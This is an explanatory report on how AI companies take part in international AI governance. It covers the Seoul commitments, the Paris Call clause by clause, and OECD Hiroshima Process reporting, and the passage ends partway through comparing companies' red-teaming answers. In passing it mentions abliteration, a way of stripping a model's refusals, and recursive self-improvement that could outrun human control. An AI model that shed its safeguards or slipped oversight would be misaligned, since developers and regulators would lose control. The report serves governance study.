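# How companies take part in international AI risk management and governance

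## What company participation means and who the parties are

International AI governance is the body of treaties, declarations, codes, standards and shared institutions through which countries try to manage AI risks that cross borders. Companies take part because a small number of private firms develop the most capable AI models, and the people who run those firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, attributes 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China. Most other countries are therefore affected by models that foreign companies made.

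### Why governments need the companies

A treaty binds the states that join it, and a company has to follow its terms only once a state has put them into national law. There is little treaty law on AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts one binding international instrument and classes the rest as soft law, meaning texts that set expectations without legal force. The binding one is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

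The wording of non-binding international texts shows how little governments can demand of companies. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. In it, states commit to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement signed by 22 national and European leaders, is similar. It asks companies for safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" but does not legally require them.

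Companies also hold most of the information. Developers know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that companies don't disclose much of this, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and the protection of intellectual property. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of what parties to a dispute can obtain from AI firms, adds expertise, technical infrastructure and logs to the list of what companies hold. The logs are the main record of how a system behaves once people use it, including what went wrong.

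An outsider cannot get round this by building a comparable model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and found that costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the resulting circular problem: a regulator needs to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish that the law covers it, but has no power to demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. If the company does not disclose the system, the regulator may not know that it exists.

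States still have power over AI companies because they control access to their markets. Chesterman also cites US export controls on advanced chips as proof that one government can restrict what developers elsewhere are able to train. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that states keep final authority over international frameworks and usually include companies only at the consultation stage. This is compatible with Chesterman's view that the consequential decisions happen inside private firms, because governments decide what an agreement says while companies decide most of what happens to a model. A company's home government, where it has its headquarters, is best placed to connect the agreement to the company's decisions. Other governments have to ask the company to cooperate or make their conditions a requirement for entering their markets.

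### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide variety of tasks) whose capabilities match or nearly match those of the best models that exist at a given time. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) records a very similar definition from a summit in May 2024. Because the best models keep improving, a model that met the definition then would fall well short today.

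A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Most frameworks center on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company adds the security measures and usage controls that the framework names. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

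A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to make and that no court enforces. A signatory is a company or government that signs a declaration, code or accord. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, grave harm, though the exact definition varies between instruments.

An AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Third-party evaluation is the testing of a model or a company's safeguards by people who do not work for the company. AI institutes, private firms and university groups can all do it. The term does not specify how much access the testers get, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outside assessors often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

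### Six forms of participation

Signing a pledge initially requires less of a company than any other form of participation. The company makes a promise to the host governments and the public about its future conduct, as 16 developers did at the Seoul summit in 2024. A company that later drops the promise can expect bad press and perhaps criticism at the next summit, but nobody can sue it on the basis of the pledge alone.

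A public report takes more work, because the company has to write up how it identifies, tests for and reduces risks. Under the Hiroshima Process, a 2023 G7 initiative, companies report through a common framework that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs. At least 20 developers had published such reports by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company that stops filing faces no sanction, but the public can see that its last report is out of date.

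With evaluator access, a company lets an AI institute or a private evaluator use the model itself, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards switched off, or gives them internal documents about how the safeguards work. This is the only form of participation that lets an outsider check what the company has said in the others. When access ends, evaluators can still test the product sold to the public, but that test is much poorer and comes after release. Bengio and colleagues caution that red teams, testers who act as attackers, often miss flaws when they have little access or time. Finding no flaws under limited access is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

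Warnings are for people who can act on them quickly. A company that discovers a new way around its safeguards, or has an incident, can tell other developers or a government agency. These warnings reveal the company's own weak spots, so it may reasonably worry about where the information ends up. Outsiders would notice a missing report, but they can hardly tell when a company stops sending warnings, because it may simply have had nothing to warn about. If it withholds a warning, the other developers and the agency remain exposed to a problem the company already knows about.

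In standards work, a company contributes staff time and technical knowledge to a standards body. The body's committees turn drafts into technical standards, which are agreed specifications of how to do something, such as how to test a model for a given hazard. A company that leaves probably hurts itself most. The committee loses some people who know how frontier models work, but it continues, and competitors get to write a standard that the company may later have to meet.

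Finally, companies propose rules to governments and international organisations, sometimes in the form of draft provisions. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a prominent case, in which the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, put proposals to a meeting of the UN Security Council. Governments can legislate without such proposals, but they would lose the companies' expertise. There is also some reason for caution, as Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept the need for regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal in practice.

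One document can cover several forms of participation. The Paris Call of November 2026 is a pledge that covers many of the other forms. In the version on the Dutch government's website, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose known risks, support outside evaluation and share information about incidents.

### Three degrees of obligation

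What a company risks by ending its participation depends less on the form of participation than on the obligation behind it. The weakest obligation is a promise with no enforcement, as in the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima reports and the Paris Call. The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. That description is fair, and it would also fit nearly every other international text on AI.

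Such promises do have an advantage over law, because a change of government does not repeal them. The White House obtained safety commitments from leading AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that these commitments stood even after President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. This does not mean that the companies honoured them.

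A stronger kind of promise can serve as evidence of legal compliance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example. Signing it is voluntary, but the underlying duties come from the AI Act, an EU law that applies to every provider of such models on the EU market. Signatories can use the code to show how they meet those duties. A company that refuses to sign, or signs and then leaves, must still demonstrate compliance another way. Bengio and colleagues report that more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025.

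A legal duty applies whether or not the company agrees to it, and an authority can act on a breach. The AI Act imposes such duties, as does SB 53, a California law that requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code as instruments that could include reporting requirements for models a company uses only in-house. None of these laws is international, but they matter abroad because the same few companies sell nearly everywhere and several of the largest are based in California. To enforce a legal duty, regulators need to know which companies it covers. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, SB 53 has no registration requirement and relies on regulators to identify the covered developers on their own.

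The same document can fall under any of the three. A company that wrote a safety framework after the Seoul summit was keeping a promise. If it writes one under the EU code, it is gathering evidence of compliance, and under SB 53 it is obeying the law. The three may produce nearly the same text, but they differ in who can demand to see it and what that party can do if it is missing or untrue.

### The main bodies and a line of events

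Seven bodies, or kinds of body, receive most of what companies contribute:

- The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, launched the Hiroshima Process and wrote its code of conduct.
- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the public reporting under that code.
- The United Nations has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, and is the only one of these bodies that nearly every state belongs to.
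- The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- The AI institutes test models for their own governments and cooperate through an international network that grew out of the Seoul summit.
- The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, passes safety information between its member companies.
- ISO and IEC, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, publish joint technical standards for AI.

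Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none.

The G7 published its code of conduct on 30 October 2023, days before the first AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. The main events since then are these:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* |
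| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Freshfields |
| September 2024 | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact | *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies make safety pledges | Bengio and colleagues |
| February 2025 | OECD reporting framework starts; AI Action Summit in Paris | *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* |
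| July 2025 | EU code of practice appears | Bengio and colleagues |
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly creates the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi | *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* |
| July 2026 | The UN scientific panel first meets | Chesterman |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models; company heads address the UN Security Council | President of the Republic of Finland; Xinhua |
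| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Government.nl |

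## Signing international pledges

The host government of an international pledge picks a date and a guest list, agrees a text with the companies it wants to sign, and publishes the text with their names. Two pledges deal most directly with frontier models. The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Companies also made commitments on other subjects in New Delhi in February 2026.

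### From invitation to published text

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the hosts in Seoul obtained the companies' agreement and announced it on the summit's first day. Only developers made promises in that text. In Paris, heads of state and government signed the same document as the chief executives, so the Call also includes government promises.

The public part of the French preparations was short. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported only three days before the meeting that Macron had invited AI practitioners, researchers and industry figures to the Élysée, the French presidential palace. About 50 people took part in Paris or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.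 The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) went online at 20:35 that evening. Its signatories refer to points of consensus from "today's discussions", but negotiators had probably settled most of the wording beforehand, given its many careful qualifications.

Not every participant in the meeting signed. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, shared alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Yet the United States did not sign, although Stanciuc lists its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, among the participants. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, each for different reasons.

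International pledges appear quickly in large part because a chief executive can sign one without a vote in any parliament. The record-keeping is also loose. A treaty has a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the authentic text and the official list of parties. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call names one, so anyone who wants to know who has signed must check government web pages, which change. The Seoul list grew from 16 names to 20. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes a note that the Call "remains open to new endorsements", and different governments have posted different lists of signatories.

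### The Seoul commitments

Nine of the 16 first signatories have their headquarters in the United States:

| Country | First signatories |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere |
| China | Zhipu AI |
| France | Mistral AI |

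The American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined the safety commitments later. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said it was the first time so many leading AI companies from different parts of the world had agreed to the same ones.

Each signatory of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, groups eight commitments under three intended outcomes.

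Five of the eight commitments fall under the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. A company assesses a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless it could adequately reduce that risk. It explains how it will stay below them, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and it keeps investing in better methods for each of these steps.

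Suppose a developer considers a model's ability to break into well-defended company networks without human help intolerable unless the model has strong safeguards. If tests show that a new model can do this, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. Work can continue if that risk is below the threshold. If no available safeguard brings it low enough, the developer has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

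This promise goes further than any other in the Seoul text, but the company controls almost everything it depends on. The company picks the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The text does set some conditions for choosing thresholds. A company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and should align its thresholds with international agreements that its home government has joined. It should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A threshold also has to be concrete enough to show whether a model has crossed it, so a bare promise to avoid unacceptable harm would not qualify.

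Even so, two companies can set very different limits for the same danger and both keep their pledge. The more cautious one may then hold back a model while its competitor releases a similar one. In response to the Seoul announcement, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called international agreement on "red lines" vital. The signatories had agreed that each of them would have such lines, but left each company to decide where to set them.

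The opening paragraphs of the text weaken the promise further by allowing a company's "approaches" to the three outcomes to evolve with the science, provided that the company publicly explains the change and its reasons. These approaches cover all eight commitments, including the fourth, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy. A company could therefore argue that it may revise even that promise if it explains why. This is a real possibility. CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, wrote in *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* that Anthropic had dropped its own pledge not to train or deploy a model before showing that its safeguards sufficed.

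The second outcome, accountability, has a single commitment. Companies are to develop and keep reviewing their internal governance, and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to carry out the first five commitments. The commitment does not specify who inside the company must approve a release, or provide for an outside audit. Outsiders would have trouble showing that a company had broken it unless they found that nobody there was responsible for safety.

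The third outcome covers transparency. Companies must publish how they are implementing the other commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Companies also make that judgement. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, such as their home governments. The text gives foreign governments no claim to the same information, which is a notable gap in an international pledge. For example, South Korea co-hosted the summit, but under this clause it can see the confidential safety details of an American model only if the American developer regards it as a trusted actor.

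Companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all" they involve governments, academics, civil society and the public in assessing their risks. A company that involves none of them can meet this commitment by saying so. The commitment may still encourage companies to involve these groups, since few would want to disclose that they don't.

Alongside the eight commitments, the signatories affirmed a list of current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find and report flaws, protection against insider threats, ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and video, and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do. The Seoul text is softer on outside testing than what some developers had accepted six months earlier at Bletchley Park, where they agreed to let the UK's AI institute test models before release. Under the Seoul text, companies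 consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and do not promise governments any access before release. Computer Weekly reported that the Bletchley agreement had already run into problems over such access.

The commitments cover only frontier models, so a company whose models fall behind the frontier remains a signatory even though most of its obligations lapse. This scope is sensible for a pledge about the most dangerous systems, but it makes the number of signatories a poor measure of how many developers the commitments constrain at any time.

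Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the promise to halt extremely risky models and called the pledge an important step towards an international regime, but said regulation would have to accompany it. The text of the pledge supports his assessment. It committed companies to publishing a document by a set date, so anyone could see who had missed the deadline, but it left the quality of the document up to them.

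### New Delhi and the change of subject

The Seoul signatories' deadline fell at the Paris summit of February 2025, whose host had other priorities. Macron used the meeting to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of company safety frameworks in hotels away from the main venue. When a pledge has no secretariat, follow-up depends on the next summit's host, who can choose not to pursue it.

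India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with official delegations from more than 80 countries. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") describes the final declaration as a set of seven pillars, including democratising access to AI resources. Companies' voluntary commitments at the summit fit this emphasis. They concern better testing of models across languages and cultures, and anonymised, aggregate data on how people use AI, which governments could use to plan for jobs and skills.

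In Seoul, companies had promised to limit what they would build or release, whereas the New Delhi commitments are about making AI more useful to more people and its economic effects easier to study. Testing in more languages has some value for safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But a developer can keep all the New Delhi promises without setting a risk threshold or holding back a dangerous model. These promises also require less sacrifice, because a developer that wants customers in India already has commercial reasons to test its models in Indian languages.

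### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Paris Call of November 2026 made severe risks the main subject again. The signatories list the efforts they are building on: the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The list does not include New Delhi. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported in September that France had not signed the Call for Control, which makes France's citation of it slightly awkward.

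The Call has three main parts, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. Some promises in it bind everyone who signed and others only developers. The verbs matter a great deal. A developer that "commits" to something has promised to do it. One that "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something has agreed that it is important or true, and could do nothing about it without breaking its word. The full text on Government.nl sorts as follows:

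| Subject | What developers agree to | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Commit to disclose them | No stated audience, format or date |
| Independent evaluation | Commit to support it | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Commit to implement them, including for training and internal use | Only for operations within the developer's control |
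| Governance with independent oversight | "Are committed to working on" it | No date for completing the work |
| Continuous risk management, real-time monitoring, internal red-teaming, protection for internal researchers | Recognize the importance | No promise to act |
| Removal of safeguards | Acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it | No promise to act |
| Serious incidents | Commit to information sharing in general; recognize the value of particular steps | No agreed mechanism |

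The disclosure clause is one of the firmest. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and the phrase "where appropriate" applies only to the evaluation clause that follows. Companies had already agreed in the Seoul list of best practices to report capabilities and limitations publicly. The Paris text adds known risks but drops the word "publicly", so a company could say it had disclosed a risk after telling only its home government.

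The qualifications nearly cancel the promise on independent evaluation. Developers promise to support it where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and also only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last phrase allows a company that now gives outside evaluators a week with a finished model to continue doing so. The clause still has some use, because an evaluator whom a company has turned away can ask why evaluation was inappropriate in that case. A company that lets in no evaluators at all for a very capable model would find it hard to answer.

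The Paris shutdown clause goes beyond anything in the Seoul text. Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model's operations, and the clause explicitly covers training and internal use. Many rules and promises about AI take effect only when a company releases a model, but this clause also covers a model that causes harm while its developer is testing it or using it to write code.

In the Paris clause, companies promised to have the means of stopping but did not say when they would use them. In Seoul, companies promised to stop if they could not keep a risk below a threshold. The two promises complement each other for a company that signed both, but a company that signed only the Paris Call has made no promise about when to stop. The clause lists "restrictions" and "pauses" alongside shutdowns as examples, so the means of stopping need not involve a full shutdown.

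The words "within their control" have the largest effect on open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot shut down copies that others run on their own computers. The Call deals with such models in a separate clause, in which developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards. The clause names abliteration, a technique that alters a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. It also stresses the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish open weights, and Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing them, so several companies might not have signed if the clause had been firmer.

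The Paris commitments on internal governance are similarly soft. Developers recognize that a company's rules must require continuous risk management, rigorous red-teaming, and reporting lines that protect its researchers. They are "committed to working on" a governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight. Independent oversight would go further than the Seoul accountability commitment, which was purely internal, but the Seoul signatories agreed to have a governance structure rather than just to work on one.

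The part on incidents opens with a commitment by policy makers, researchers and developers to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. In the detailed sentences that follow, the signatories only recognize the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. They also recognize the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text covers warnings between companies, between governments, and between companies and governments, but does not name anyone to receive them.

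Two promises that bind all signatories could matter more than the clauses for developers. One is to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format and set up a public repository. If signatories did this, outsiders could compare different companies' models much more easily. But nobody is responsible for running the repository, and each signatory would presumably decide which of its own findings are sensitive.

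The other is a commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under their oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. This is the strictest sentence in the Call, but it has no effect where the authorities have no standards. The text does not specify whether a company must comply with the standards of its home country or those of every country where it sells. The home government of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI is the United States, which has not signed.

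Governments took on less. They committed to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. On liability, they only recognized that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The stated aims are to protect those affected and to give AI companies legal certainty, one of the few things the Call offers companies in return.

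### Differences between the official versions

The Call's title, wording and signatories differ across three governments' pages. It is a "Paris Call" on the Élysée's page, a "Joint declaration on Paris call" on the Canadian page and a "Paris Declaration" on the Dutch page.

The Canadian page lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The Dutch page, dated a day later, lists the same states plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the same companies except Sakana AI. Only the Canadian page lists civil society signatories: Bengio's organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

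Late endorsements would explain the three extra states, although the Dutch page dates every signature to 9 November. The British case fits this explanation. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the prime minister's part in the discussion without mentioning a signature, but it was published more than two hours before the Élysée posted the text. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is missing from the later list, which new endorsements cannot explain. Stanciuc still counted it among ten companies on the evening of 10 November, so a clerical error seems more likely than a withdrawal. The pledge has no depositary, so no authoritative list exists to settle the matter.

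The versions differ by one term. In the Canadian version, the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch and Élysée versions add "verification". Since the Élysée is the host, its wording is probably the agreed one, and the Canadian page may reproduce a slightly earlier draft. The term is not trivial, because verification means that somebody other than the company checks whether it has done what it promised. But it appears only once, in the introduction, and none of the clauses that follow sets up a procedure for it, so the practical obligations are the same in either version.

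### CeSIA's criticism and the case for a flexible text

CeSIA complained that the Call "lacks teeth", and Stanciuc also reports that it contains no shared risk limits. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, likewise found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how effective they could be without the United States and China.

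CeSIA fairly clearly wants much more than the Paris Call offers. In *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued during the UN General Assembly in September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems in a cycle that could outrun human control. Such a limit would apply to every developer, whatever its own framework allowed. The Paris Call's signatories want to establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management, which could one day include shared limits, but they did not promise that it would.

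The Call is weaker on thresholds than the Seoul pledge, which required every signatory to set its own. Five of the ten companies on the Canadian list (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) had already signed in Seoul and remain under that pledge. The other five did not sign in Seoul, and the Call does not ask them to set any threshold.

There is still a reasonable case for the looser text. The signatories make very different products. Synthesia sells AI-generated video and Black Forest Labs makes image models, so a common limit on, say, help with biological weapons would have little relevance to either, while promises about disclosure and shutdown make sense for both. Methods of measuring dangerous capabilities also change quickly, so a numerical limit from 2026 might soon be too strict or too lax. An open text can also gain supporters after the event, as the Dutch list suggests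 it did within a day. The safety groups disagreed about whether to support the Call, though a group can want binding limits and still think a weak common text is better than none. AI Safety Connect, which had joined CeSIA in calling for limits in September, is one of the Call's civil society signatories.

This argument explains why the Paris text sets no shared limits better than it explains why signatories don't have to deliver anything. The Seoul text also let companies choose their own thresholds and revise their approach, but it required each of them to publish a particular document by a particular date. The Paris signatories could have promised a first set of standardised evaluation results by mid-2027, or named an office to receive incident reports, without agreeing on a single risk limit. Broad membership might have justified the loose wording, but Google, Meta and the two leading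 AI powers were all absent. The next obvious occasion to add dates and duties is the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027, for which 10 Downing Street has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda and advance work on international standards.

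## Reporting to the OECD under the Hiroshima Process

Under the Hiroshima Process, OECD staff run a standing questionnaire on how organisations manage the risks of AI, and they publish every completed copy on one website. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call names an office to collect what companies write about their safety work. Companies that fill in the questionnaire mostly describe what they already do and make few new promises about their models. The headings follow a code of conduct the G7 wrote in 2023.

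### The code's eleven actions

G7 leaders started the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe the two main texts that came out of it (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). One contains principles for everybody who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI. The other is the code of conduct, which gives developers more detailed but still voluntary guidance. Under its eleven actions, a developer should:

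1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release;
2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release;
3. publicly report what its systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
4. share information and report incidents to other companies, governments, civil society and researchers;
5. adopt and disclose policies on governance, risk management and privacy;
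6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insider threats;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks;
8. prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks;
9. prioritise systems that address major problems such as climate change, disease and poor education;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them;
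11. control the data that goes into its systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The list of eleven actions is so broad that a company could report at length on watermarks, privacy and tuberculosis diagnosis without discussing the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address. None of the actions requires the kind of threshold those commitments call for.

For its first months, the code had no follow-up process. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, G7 ministers promised to monitor how companies applied it, and the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that they asked the OECD for a monitoring mechanism. That summer, the OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries. It launched the final version on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting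 Framework*, just before the Paris summit.

### From questionnaire to public report

KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company whose subsidiary ELYZA develops AI models, was among the first to report. It qualified because Japan is an OECD member. Companies also qualify if their country belongs to the Global Partnership on AI or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima Process but whose companies could not report under this rule. One was the United Arab Emirates, home to two Seoul signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

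The first version had 39 questions in seven sections: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, internal governance and incidents, content authentication, safety research, and benefits to society. The sections do not follow the order of the code. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* shows that the first section covers actions 1, 4, 6 and 10. There was no page limit. KDDI's answers filled 17 pages, while those in Bogen and colleagues' sample ranged from nine pages, by a small German consultancy, to 60, by Microsoft.

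When a company submits its answers, it attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, checks only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Staff may ask for supporting information, which stays private, but they don't assess whether the answers are true.

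The OECD then publishes the whole report under the company's name. KDDI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 18 April 2025, which put it in the first group of 19. Companies that have also committed to the code appear with their logos under the OECD's HAIP Brand.

OECD analysts then compare the answers across companies. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's September 2025 analytical paper by Perset and Fialho Esposito, draws on 20 submissions, including KDDI's. The OECD's later web pages refer to 25 analysed reports, which is the total for 2025 and includes five released between 15 October and 29 December, after the paper was published.

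An organization that reports is supposed to do so again at least every 12 months. KDDI filed again in 2026, more than a year after its first report, because the OECD didn't open the new version of the questionnaire until the end of May. The OECD seems to have enforced the rule loosely.

### Who reports

On 30 November 2026 the OECD website had 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 11 countries:

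| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |

The G7 presidency probably explains much of the change. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the presidency and hosted the launch of the new version. Most of the ten are not internationally significant AI developers; they include the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt. Japan's high numbers similarly reflect its role as founder of the process and its heavy domestic reliance on voluntary cooperation.

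The 60 reports come from about 44 organisations, because 16 of the 25 that reported in 2025 did so again. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the 16, and Google apparently is too, although it stayed out of the Paris Call. Amazon and SoftBank had not yet filed a second report, and the list includes no reports from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

Governments have joined far more readily than companies. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the US-based Center for AI and Digital Policy, reports that the Friends Group, the countries that support the process, had 66 members in March 2026. Joining takes more work for a company, which has to answer several dozen questions and publish the answers, than for a government, which endorses principles.

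### One question, four answers

The OECD asked organisations in question 1c of the first version how they test, for example through red-teaming, whether a model or system is fit to leave development. Four answers from April 2025 show how much the reports differ.

OpenAI's *Transparency Report* (2025) states that more than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o before its launch. They spoke 45 languages between them and had months of access to successive versions of the model. The report also names outside assessors, including the US and UK AI institutes and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo. For o1, it links to the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, which includes some of METR's and Apollo's findings. Readers can therefore check part of OpenAI's answer against what other organisations have published.

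KDDI described an internal review in which staff complete a risk checklist while planning an AI system, and internal auditors then interview them about their answers. The company also consults an advisory board of outside experts when needed. The procedure is sensible for a firm that mostly builds services, but it examines a plan, and the question was about testing. Elsewhere in its report, KDDI mentions tests in an isolated environment before commercial launch but does not describe them.

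The smallest of the four, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, had not tested anything yet. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) is the work of one person, who had designed a red-teaming method for AI in education. The method would simulate biased feedback, deliberate misuse and unexpected interactions with students. The author acknowledges that no school had used the framework, but a reader who looked only at this question could miss that.

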